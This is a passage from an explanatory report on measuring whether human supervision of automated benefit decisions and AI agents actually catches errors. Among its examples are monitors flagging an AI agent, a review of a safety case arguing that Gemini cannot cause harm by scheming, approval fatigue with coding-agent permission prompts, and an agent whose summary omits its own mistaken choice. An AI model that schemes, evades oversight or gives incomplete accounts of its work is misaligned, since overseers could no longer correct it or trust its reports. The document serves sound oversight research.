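A low override rate can also be correct, since caseworkers should accept 99% of recommendations if 99% are right. The ICO seems to have recognised this early. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarised the ICO's concern as reviewers who both routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

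Review times provide some of the missing evidence, if the log is accurate.

| Overrides | Time per claim | Possible explanations | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Seconds | Caseworkers sign without reading | Find out why; extra training won't help if they lack time |
| Few | Long enough for a proper check | The software is good, or caseworkers defer to it after reading the file | Seed errors |
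| Many | Seconds | Caseworkers distrust the software or follow a crude rule of their own | Recheck the overrides |
| Many | Long enough for a proper check | The software is poor, or caseworkers are too suspicious | Recheck the overrides and measure the software's error rate |

The office should break these figures down by recommendation, because an average can hide rubber-stamping, as in the ICO's recruitment example. Long review times can also mislead, because a caseworker may leave a file open during lunch.

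*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends recording reviewers' judgments before they see the machine's recommendation. The office could then count how often caseworkers changed a correct decision to match a wrong recommendation. This count would be more direct evidence of automation bias than an override rate.

### Random assignment

In a randomised test, the office draws lots to decide which claims caseworkers review. Someone who doesn't know which claims the caseworkers reviewed then works out the right decision for every claim, and the office compares the error rates for reviewed and unreviewed claims. Langer and colleagues report that participants in the 2025 research seminar suggested a similar test, measuring a system's performance with and without oversight.

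When software makes recommendations, auditors can make much of this comparison without an experiment, because the log records what the software would have decided. Random assignment is more useful for measuring effects that the log can't show, such as whether review delays payments or leaves fewer claimants in rent arrears. It also suits tests of supervision by a person on the loop, because their intervention changes what a running system does next.

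The main drawback is that the test needs many claims. Suppose review corrects 72 of every 100 errors in the claims it reaches and adds none, so the error rate falls from 1% to 0.28%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the office would need about 1,900 claims in each group. Working out the right decisions for both groups, at 15 minutes per claim, would take 950 hours, or about two months of the four caseworkers' review time.

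The office could test fewer claims if it chose only those likely to contain errors. If 6% of the recommendations were wrong, about 310 claims in each group would be enough. But if the caseworkers also overturned 2% of the correct recommendations, the new errors would cancel part of the benefit, and the office would need about 1,200 claims in each group.

A lottery is a defensible way to choose which claims get reviewed, though it may seem unfair to claimants who get no review. The four caseworkers can properly check only 19% of claims, so most claimants go without a proper check anyway. The office shouldn't remove review from suspensions, where a mistake can lead to someone losing their home. For these claims, it could compare two kinds of review, for example with and without the payslip on the screen.

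### Timed intervention and stop drills

If supervision depends on someone stopping the system, the assessor needs to know how long that takes. In a drill at the benefits office, a tester could introduce a fault, such as an update that suspends payments to everyone paid weekly, into a realistic copy of the system. The tester would then record when an alert appears, when someone begins to investigate, when they decide to stop the system, and when the suspensions end. The whole process, starting from the introduction of the fault, has to take less time than the fault would take to cause harm.

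Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar measure and illustrate it with an incident that OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began. A drill timed only until someone opened the alert would have recorded 18 minutes and missed almost 90% of the delay.

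A drill should also produce more alerts than usual. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 alerts and reviewers could handle 50 a week, clearing the backlog could take years, though they accept that people might work faster in an emergency. At the benefits office, a fault that affected 1,000 claims would require 250 hours of checking.

The tester should confirm that the stop leaves the system in a safe state, with correct payments still going out, and that someone restores the suspended payments. Staff who expect a drill at 10 a.m. on Tuesday will probably do better than they would on a Friday evening with the manager away. Even a surprise drill is only one observation, and five successful drills in a row support a success rate of only 55%, by the same calculation as for seeded errors.

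### Coverage, detection and remediation

To estimate how many errors supervision corrects overall, an assessor can multiply three rates:

Share of errors corrected = coverage × detection rate × remediation rate

The remediation rate is the share of detected errors that the office corrects before they cause serious harm. The assessor can measure it by following each detected error until the claimant receives the right decision. If the payment software stores rejections as comments, the rate may be zero.

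Suppose the office checks a random 19% of its claims, catches 80% of the errors in them, and corrects 90% of the errors it catches. Then 0.19 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.137, so the office corrects about 14 of the month's 100 errors. The other 86 or so take effect, even though the office could truthfully report a detection rate of 80%.

The product also shows where improvement would help most. If the caseworkers caught every error in the claims they checked, they would correct 17 errors instead of 14. If they checked twice as many claims equally well, they would correct 27. Measuring the detection rate more precisely would add little here, since the whole interval from 71% to 87% gives between 12 and 15 corrected errors.

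Choosing claims by risk raises coverage without more staff. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are. If, as before, simple rules select 1,000 claims containing 60 of the 100 errors, the office would correct 43 errors at the same detection and remediation rates. It could use its remaining 230 hours to review a random 920 of the other 9,000 claims. These would contain about four more errors, and the office would correct about three of them, bringing the total to 46.

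The random checks find few errors, but the office needs them to estimate how many errors its rules miss. If it checked only the claims that the rules selected, it could believe that the rules catch every error when they catch only 60%.

Some systems' errors are easier to pick out for review than others'. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the two to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this large difference in how much review each system needed.

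An assessor can also measure coverage and detection together by seeding errors among all 10,000 claims, instead of only among those that people review. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this kind of end-to-end test for AI companies. If claims are selected for review at random, the caseworkers would catch about 15 of 100 seeded errors on average.

A single product can hide several important facts:

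- **Severity.** The 14 corrected errors could all be wrongful payments. The office should calculate the product separately for suspensions. If it checked all 1,500 of them, it would correct about 11 of the 15 wrongful ones.
- **Clustered errors.** A faulty update might cause 60 errors in one day. If a caseworker recognised the first few, the manager could stop the system and correct them all. If nobody recognised that kind of error, all 60 would get through. The monthly average describes neither case.
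- **False alarms.** If the caseworkers wrongly overturned 1% of the correct recommendations they checked, they would add 19 errors while correcting 14.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Some claims depend on judgment, such as whether two people who share a flat live as a couple. A tester can't seed an error in such a claim unless people agree that it is an error. The office could ask three experienced caseworkers to decide a set of these claims independently, use the ones on which all three agree in the test, and report the disputed ones separately.

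For disputed claims, the assessor can still test consistency, for example by giving two caseworkers the same claim with different names or dates of birth. Any difference in their decisions would need an explanation. But consistent decisions can be wrong, because a whole office can share the same prejudice.

Agreement among experts has similar limits. *Beyond accuracy* evaluated its AI system against labels that people had assigned, but warns that those labels are judgments and may be wrong. The assessor must also choose a standard of fairness, because the definitions can't all be satisfied at once, as Langer and colleagues note in their paper on compliance testing.

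### Unfairness across many cases

Participants in the research seminar distinguished risks to individuals from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination. Seeding single files can't test whether anyone would notice long-term discrimination, such as that against claimants with foreign documents in the earlier example.

The tester could instead give the person who reviews monthly results realistic invented data in which one group's suspension rate is twice what it should be. The tester would record whether the reviewer noticed, how many months it took, and whether they could get the software changed.

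Such patterns are hard to detect in small groups. Suppose that in a given month 15% of all claimants face suspension, and a group of 20 has six suspensions instead of the expected three. Six or more would occur by chance in about one month in 15. The reviewer would need several months of data before drawing a conclusion, and some claimants would lose money in the meantime.

### Staff who know about the test

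Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch problems in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. This may partly explain why the radiologists described earlier missed fewer cancers in a test session than in the clinic.

Keeping the tests completely secret would be impractical and unfair to employees. The screeners studied by Buser and colleagues knew about the projected threats but not which bags would contain them. The benefits office could likewise announce that it seeds errors without revealing when. It could also ask caseworkers to report any claim that looks invented, and leave the test claims they recognise out of the results.

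Telling caseworkers immediately whether they caught an error, as airports do, helps them learn but also reveals which claims were fake. An office that wants an unbiased measurement should wait until the test is over to give this feedback. If managers tie bonuses or penalties to the results, caseworkers will have a strong reason to learn to recognize the fakes and to warn one another.

### Seeding cases that affect real people

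The office should never introduce an error into a real person's claim, because if the caseworker missed it, the test would cause a wrongful suspension. At the airport, screeners who find a projected threat must inspect the image again without it, so that the test doesn't hide a real weapon. Invented claims can similarly protect real people if the payment software blocks the claims' effects and someone checks that the block works before the test begins.

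Invented claims can still affect people outside the office. A conscientious caseworker might phone the employer named on a payslip in an invented claim, so the tester should supply a number that the test team will answer. The ICO lists "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information, as an option for testing them. Before trying it, the office should consider whether that information could reach a real claimant's file.

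The test also takes time away from real claims. At 15 minutes each, 29 seeded errors take just over seven hours, in which the caseworkers could have checked 29 more real claims. At an error rate of 1%, those claims would contain an error in only about one month in four, so knowing the detection rate seems worth the lost time. If a blind second review finds a real wrongful suspension, the office must restore the payment at once, even if that reveals the test.

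## What can records and audits prove?

An assessor visiting the benefits office will probably receive documents long before anyone agrees to a test with seeded errors. One might be a policy stating that a caseworker reviews every suspension. That statement could mean that management has adopted the rule, that the office follows it, or that the reviews catch errors, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

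### Described, in place and effective

Financial auditors test separately whether a control is designed effectively and whether it operates effectively. A control is designed effectively if it would prevent the failure when people carry it out as intended. To show that it operates effectively, an auditor needs evidence of what people did over a period. An audit standard on the website of the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, has separate headings for design and operating effectiveness. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a US standard for auditing companies' financial controls, also refers to tests of operating effectiveness. A commentary published by Mondaq applies this thinking to policies that promise "human review" of AI outputs.

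| Claim about the review of suspensions | Evidence that can support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The office has described it | Policy, job descriptions, training slides | Nobody follows them |
| The design could work | Timed checks, staff hours, number of files, a list of the documents a reviewer needs | Staff do something else |
| It is in place | One claim followed from arrival to payment, permission settings, a trial of the "reject" button, interviews | The assessor saw a few claims on one day |
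| It operates effectively | Several months of logs, rechecked overrides, seeded errors, follow-up of each detected error | The software or the staff have changed since |

Testing the design often takes the least effort. The earlier capacity calculation rules out a policy of fully checking all 10,000 claims, so the assessor can reject that design without a site visit.

The phrase "operates effectively" can be ambiguous. An auditor who pulls 25 files and finds 25 signatures might report that the control operated as intended. But Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness as requiring a reduction in harm, and signatures are no evidence of that. Anyone who relies on an audit report should find out which meaning the auditor meant.

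Interviews can uncover things that no document records, such as a manager who complains about overrides, so the assessor should talk to caseworkers without their managers present. People take more care when someone is watching them work. If a caseworker spends 12 minutes on each file during the visit but the log shows three minutes on other days, the log is the better guide to normal practice.

The commentary on Mondaq lists eight elements of a working control: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. The trigger is easy to overlook. If the office promises extra review for "complex" claims, a person or a system has to identify them, and any complex claim that is missed won't get the extra review.

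### The documentation schema

Manheim and Homewood propose a form with seven fields for documenting each method of supervision. Suppose the benefits office has adopted the narrower arrangement described earlier, in which caseworkers fully check all 1,500 suspensions and a sample of payments. Its entry for suspensions might look like this:

| Field | What it should contain | Entry for the benefits office |
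|---|---|---|
| Oversight / control | A name or brief description | Caseworker approval of suspensions |
| Time-scope and type | Whether the method applies before, during or after operation, and what type it is | During operation, before each suspension takes effect; human control |
| Purpose / risks mitigated | The relevant risks from the organisation's risk register | Wrongful suspension after the software misreads a payslip or household size |
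| Human involvement | What people do | In the loop: a caseworker opens the documents, compares the figures, then approves or rejects |
| Feasibility conditions | What must be true for the method to work | 15 minutes per file; all four caseworkers at work; current payslip available; "reject" stops the suspension |
| Failure modes | How the method can fail or leave a risk unaddressed | Caseworkers defer to the software; nobody recognises a new payslip format; most wrongful payments go unseen |
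| Review plan | How and when someone reviews the method | Seeded errors twice a year and after every software update; monthly check of time per file |

Feasibility conditions and failure modes are probably the most useful fields for assessors, because they contain statements assessors can check. For example, an assessor can compare "15 minutes per file" with the log, while "adequate time for review" would be too vague to check.

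Feasibility conditions can also stop being met even if the software doesn't change. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain. If the operator starts using the car to transport children, nobody on board can take over. In the benefits office, a new rule that let claimants send photographs of payslips might lengthen each check from 15 minutes to 25. Checking the 1,500 suspensions would then take 625 hours.

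The form has no field for measured performance, so an office could complete all seven fields thoughtfully without finding out how many errors its caseworkers catch. Manheim and Homewood discuss metrics separately and consider them rudimentary. The form would be better with an eighth field for the latest detection and false-alarm rates, with the date and size of the test.

### What a maturity level shows

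Manheim and Homewood also offer a scale for judging how mature an organisation's supervision is, which they adapted from a Microsoft model for responsible AI:

1. Teams don't define the risks, or they use supervision methods without measuring them or knowing how they address the risks. They publish nothing about the process.
2. Teams publicise measures based on a patchy view of the risks, and those measures miss important ones.
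3. Teams map risks and supervision methods publicly and correctly but lack a full process for monitoring all the important risks.
4. Teams match risks with appropriate supervision and publish this along with the model, but only for some phases of development or without continuous monitoring and planned public reviews.
5. Teams address all appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed in similar systems. They publish their measures before even internal use, monitor for changes and prepare for the risks that remain.

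None of the levels requires a minimum detection rate. The hypothetical office described earlier that catches only 10 errors in 100 might reach level 5 if it mapped its risks well, published everything and monitored appeals and software changes. The office that catches 80 might not reach level 2 if it published nothing.

A high level is therefore evidence of good risk management and disclosure. These may well help an office catch errors, since an office that monitors its own supervision is more likely to notice when that supervision is failing. But Manheim and Homewood present no data on whether organisations at higher levels catch more errors, and an office that monitors supervision only by counting appeals will miss every claimant who doesn't appeal.

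The emphasis on publication is justified. Without public or externally reviewed documentation, they argue, outsiders can't tell a real safeguard from "performative safety-washing". The office that catches 80 errors may be doing excellent work, but claimants couldn't check that for themselves. Requiring measured detection and false-alarm rates at levels 4 and 5 would be a simple improvement.

### A safety case for supervision

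Manheim and Homewood suggest that developers and deployers could justify their supervision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The benefits office could build one around the single claim that, on average, no more than six wrongful suspensions a month will take effect.

The argument might be that the software recommends about 15 wrongful suspensions a month, and that caseworkers check every suspension, detect at least 71% of the errors and correct 90% of those they detect. That would leave at most about 5.4 wrongful suspensions a month (15 × (1 − 0.71 × 0.90)).

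Each step needs its own evidence. A log of opened documents could support the claim that caseworkers check every suspension. The 71% is the lower end of the interval from the earlier test with 100 seeded errors, and the 90% is the remediation rate, which the office has to measure separately.

The figure of 15 is harder to support. Suppose an experienced colleague blindly rechecked 300 suspensions, which would take 75 hours, and found that the software was wrong about three. The true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. At 2.9%, the software would recommend over 40 wrongful suspensions a month, of which about 16 would take effect, far more than the office claimed. A reviewer should look for weak steps like this one, because strong evidence elsewhere doesn't make up for them.

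The case should also state what would make it lapse, such as a software update or the loss of a caseworker. The three remaining caseworkers would have 360 hours a month, enough to check 1,440 suspensions, so the claim that caseworkers check all 1,500 would no longer be true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar rule for audits of AI companies, in which findings expire automatically when an important assumption fails.

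Safety engineers call a doubt that could undermine the argument a "defeater". *Defeater Cards* (2026) has a template for recording each one, with fields for the affected claim, the trigger, the severity, the monitoring and the remaining risk. One card for the benefits office might contain the doubt that the seeded payslips were easier to spot than real errors.

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to pass. The office manager who designed the review process, for example, may look for evidence that it works and stop once there is enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows what outside reviewers can find. It covers a review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims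 that its developer did not intend.

Part of that argument relied on human supervision. Google DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. It labelled the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph of assertion. They also found counterexamples in which nobody was hiding anything, such as a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

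The reviewers also objected that the case did not describe what the oversight consisted of, or what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. They found these problems by trying to show that the system was unsafe, which included writing "counter-cases" against the main steps of the argument. Someone could do the same for the benefits office by using the same logs to argue that caseworkers approve most suspensions without reading them.

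This kind of review is slow. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case in a deployment decision or published it as research. They praised the case's clarity and regarded its gaps as typical of the field.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a later analysis that builds on Google DeepMind's case, includes a table of defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail. According to one entry, the drafters withdrew a premise about equivalent oversight because it lacked evidence. According to another, continued use of AI agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, and more evidence won't remove this doubt. The benefits office has the same problem, because caseworkers who pass a test this spring may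 trust the software more by autumn.

### What a log must contain

Suppose a claimant loses a month's benefit and a regulator asks whether anyone could have prevented it. The office's log shows that a caseworker approved the suspension at 14:02, but not whether the caseworker or anyone else could have stopped it.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a single-author technical report, proposes that a record can settle a yes-or-no question about an event only if it identifies the event as the kind the law is concerned with and includes the relationship on which the answer depends. A log of actions and timestamps, for example, can't settle whether a person could have intervened, because it doesn't show who had the authority to do so at that moment or whether they had enough time.

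For the suspension at 14:02, the office would need to record:

- whether the caseworker's account had permission to reject the recommendation at that time, and whether a rejection would have stopped the suspension;
- when the recommendation and the payslip became available to the caseworker;
- when the suspension took effect;
- how many other files the caseworker had to finish by then.

The last item isn't in Janssen's report but can change the answer. If the file arrived at 10:00 and the suspension took effect at 16:00, the caseworker seems to have had six hours for a 15-minute check. If 40 other suspensions had the same deadline, the caseworker needed more than ten hours to check them all.

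*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed software architecture for AI agents, has a similar list for human decisions: who approved, with what authority, what information they had in front of them, what they decided and when, and what they changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers should give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the system, and that someone should audit a sample of the agreements. Requiring reasons for both would remove the extra work that now discourages caseworkers from overriding the system. Caseworkers may paste in the same sentence every time, but an auditor can easily spot that.

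Janssen's criterion is close to true by definition, since nobody can learn a fact from a record that doesn't contain it. In practice, it is useful as a checklist for deciding what to record. The office may not need a new logging system, because it could combine the existing log with the staff rota and the history of account permissions. Janssen plans to test the criterion by giving three panels of experts different versions of the same records, but has not reported results.

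Even a log that meets the criterion may be false or incomplete. Tamper-evident logs address part of this problem by making later changes detectable. In a common design, each entry includes a code that the software calculates from the previous entry, so the codes no longer match if someone alters an old entry. But matching codes don't show that an entry was true when it was made. If a caseworker signs files with a colleague's password, for example, the log will record the colleague's name.

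An unaltered record can also cover less than it seems to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, the recording stopped at 8,388,608 bytes, the most its software could read, so those records may have covered only part of the content. A benefits office could have the same problem if it exports its log to a spreadsheet with a row limit. The paper recommends stating with every important record whether the observation was complete, which cases it was drawn from and what it left out.

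A log can't show that a caseworker paid attention. A caseworker who had a payslip open for four minutes may have read it or may have been on the phone. A log can sometimes rule attention out, because a caseworker who never opened the payslip can't have checked its date. Logs can't directly reveal the errors that caseworkers missed, either.

### Who audits, and what they may see

The office could ask its own staff to examine these records. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), internal audits help organisations improve their systems, but outsiders tend not to find them credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. External auditors have less reason to protect the office, but they still depend on the records it has kept, and the paper lists poor documentation and missing logs among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

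An external auditor paid by the office also has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, rules against companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the auditor and the company. They don't consider these safeguards enough for the two highest of their four levels of assurance. At the third level, the money must come from someone other than the company under audit.

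The levels also differ in how much the auditor may see.

| Level of assurance | Typical duration | What auditors can do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test one system from outside, read selected documents, interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice |
| Moderate | Months | Repeat some internal tests, examine decision records, interview staff across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
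| High | Several years | Examine any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception |
| Very high | Continuous | Make unannounced inspections and verify hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues designed this scale for leading AI companies. They roughly estimated that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. A benefits office is much simpler to audit, but the difference between limited and moderate assurance matters there too. An auditor who reads the policy and interviews the manager has to take the office's word for most things. To go further, the auditor needs to choose which files to sample, speak to caseworkers privately and rerun the seeded-error test.

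Auditors also have to test more than the individual parts. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), aerospace auditors must be external, follow a traceable process, and test the whole system for system-level faults. AI audits often fall short of this. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which over 57% of responsible-AI measures examined the model and only 3% examined the full system. In the benefits office, the software and the caseworkers could each pass their own tests while the payment system still stored rejections as comments.

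One review covers 58 works on auditing how AI systems fit together, selected from a search in late 2024. Nearly two-thirds propose an approach instead of applying an existing one, so there is little experience to show which audit methods work.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's work is also a proposal. They would grade an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

- **Who controls and pays the auditor?** Self-review scores 0, an outside firm that the audited organisation pays scores 2, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays scores 3.
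- **What AI components do the auditor and the audited system share?** The same model and tools score 0, because the two systems are likely to make the same mistakes.
- **Who could have altered the evidence?** The agent's own account scores 0 and ordinary logs under the provider's control score 1. Higher scores require records that outsiders can check for tampering.

Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a conventional audit sufficient for software that scores applications for a person to decide, which roughly describes the benefits system, but their questions are still useful there. If the office paid an outside firm to recheck claims by hand using the supplier's ordinary logs, the firm would score 2 for control and up to 3 for shared components, but only 1 for evidence. The lowest score becomes the overall grade, so better records would raise it, but paying for a more independent firm wouldn't.

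Readers of an audit report should look at all three scores, because a single grade can mislead. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an internal team with different AI components and excellent evidence gets a grade of 1 and catches at least 51.6% of each type of fault. An audit that scores 2 on every question gets a higher grade but catches as little as 45.8% of the faults of some types. These percentages follow from assumed values, so they don't measure any real audit.

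Auditors who use AI may come to rely on it too much, and so develop the same automation bias they check for in caseworkers. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports a study in which 71 auditors tested AI shopping assistants. With help from AI agents, they tried a broader range of attacks and succeeded more often, but they also relied more on assessments and reports the AI had written.

### Ranking the evidence

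The evidence for supervision can be ranked by how strong a conclusion it permits, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Policy text, contracts and training slides | The office has stated what should happen |
| Completed documentation schema | The office has considered how supervision could fail, and outsiders have something to check |
| Signatures and approval records | Someone using those accounts approved the files at those times |
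| Walkthrough and trial of the controls | The controls worked for the cases tried, on that day |
| Logs of authority, information, timing and workload | Caseworkers could have intervened in particular cases |
| Seeded errors and blind reviews run by the office | Caseworkers caught a measured share of errors, if the office ran the tests fairly |
| The same tests designed and run by an independent assessor with full access | The detection rate lies within a stated range, for these kinds of error and under these working conditions |

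A safety case has no row of its own because it is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest step. The order can change over time. If the supplier has replaced the software since an independent test, a test the office ran last month may be better evidence.

The ranking applies to claims that supervision works. Much weaker evidence can show that it doesn't. If the log shows that caseworkers opened the payslip database for only 200 of last month's 1,500 suspensions, the office can't claim that they checked the payslips in the other 1,300, however well they scored in a test.

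## Can people supervise AI agents that work for hours on their own?

In the example so far, the caseworkers judge one recommendation per claim. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and email, with little human input. Suppose the benefits office replaces its software with an agent that looks up documents, writes to claimants and employers, updates the file, and then pays or suspends the claim. If the agent averages 40 actions per claim, it will take 400,000 actions a month. With 480 hours for review, the caseworkers would have 4.3 seconds per action.

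Harm can also build up from steps that look harmless. Say the agent finds two addresses for a claimant and picks the old one. It writes there to ask for a current payslip, gets no reply within 14 days, and suspends the claim. A caseworker who saw only the last step would find a request, a deadline and no reply. The agent's summary might read "claimant did not respond to a request for documents", which is accurate but leaves out the agent's mistaken choice of address.

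Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of the 40 actions is right 99.9% of the time, and mistakes are independent, about 3.9% of claims, or 390 a month, contain at least one wrong action, though many of the wrong actions wouldn't change the decision. A caseworker who checked actions one at a time would see only about one wrong action in every 1,000, and people often miss errors that rare.

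The office could place its caseworkers at several points in the agent's work.

| What people do | What they see | What they can miss | Time available in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | One action, before it happens | Harm that comes from the sequence | 4.3 seconds for each of 400,000 actions |
| Approve a plan | The intended steps, before work starts | Departures from the plan, and facts that emerge later | 2.9 minutes for each of 10,000 plans |
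| Watch and interrupt | The work as it happens | Anything that happens while they look elsewhere | Depends on how many claims are in progress at once |
| Review finished work | The result, with a log or a summary | Steps the record leaves out, and harm already done | 2.9 minutes for each of 10,000 claims |

### Approving each action

Of the agent's 400,000 actions, the office might require approval only for those that send a letter, change a record or stop a payment. If each claim involved three such actions, the caseworkers would get 30,000 requests a month and have just under a minute for each.

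Software developers already work this way with coding agents, and many of them seem to stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Like a low override rate, this figure alone does little to show whether people review what they approve.

Anthropic also ran what amounts to a seeded-error test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts.

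This decline is called approval fatigue. In the benefits office, a caseworker who spent just under a minute on each request would reach the fiftieth after about 48 minutes of review, so most of the day's requests would come after that.

The sample is large enough to put the detection rate for this test between about 12% and 16%. The rate in real work could be higher, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the long sessions may have differed from the short ones in other ways. It also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. It published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts work badly. But even if the true rate were three times as high, people would still approve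 more than half of the dangerous commands.

Many users had also stopped receiving some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An assessor who read only the product's description would conclude that a person approves each action, so assessors should also check users' settings.

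### Approving a plan

People engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, against 3% of permission requests. This shows that users are willing to refuse a plan, but not that they catch dangerous ones, because they may reject a plan just to ask for a different feature. Still, a plan shows the steps together, so a reviewer can see how one leads to another.

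The weakness of a plan is that the agent writes it before it knows much about the case. In the benefits office, the plan might be "Verify income, request any missing document, then decide," whether the claimant has one address or two. The agent makes the wrong choice later, when it opens the file. A plan can also leave its limits unstated, so that the agent takes an action nobody expected without contradicting the plan.

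Plan approval would work better if the agent had to ask again before doing anything outside the plan. Technical limits would have to enforce this, since an agent that misjudges a claim may also misjudge whether an action is within the plan. An assessor could compare a sample of plans with the logs and count the actions that nobody had approved, either as part of the plan or when the agent asked again.

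### Watching and interrupting

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from its coding agent and its public API, which other companies use to build their own products. The researchers could follow whole sessions in the coding agent, but on the API they could see only single tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the data in order to protect privacy.

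New users of the coding agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but have moved from approving its actions to monitoring them.

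The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures less favourably, reporting that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because neither rate measures how many harmful actions users missed. Users also often interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

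The comparison may also partly reflect who stays with the product. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been confident from the start.

People seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. On Anthropic's API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. As possible reasons for the gap, Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users.

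The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a person can watch most turns from start to finish. But the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025. Few people will watch closely for that long, and nobody at the benefits office can watch an agent through a 14-day wait for a letter. A supervisor would instead need an alert at the right moment.

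Sometimes the agent provides one by asking a question. Anthropic's coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent is unsure. In the benefits office, an agent that noticed the two addresses and asked which was current would prevent the wrongful suspension, but it would not ask if it were confident that the old address was correct.

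Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anything safer. The test with the dangerous commands supports this argument, but it doesn't show that monitoring an agent and interrupting it works better. Nobody has published a comparable test of how often people who monitor an agent stop it in time. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, Anthropic notes, because people can run it and see whether it works, but they have no similarly quick way to check a decision about someone's benefits.

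### Reviewing the finished work

Software companies usually review work at the end. A developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and a colleague checks it before the company merges it into the product. The reviewer sees the finished work but can still stop it from taking effect.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened to this review when output doubled at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared the change in each developer's output after they adopted AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

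Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5, so it accounts for only part of the increase. The size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to adopt AI.

The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

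| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed at all | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

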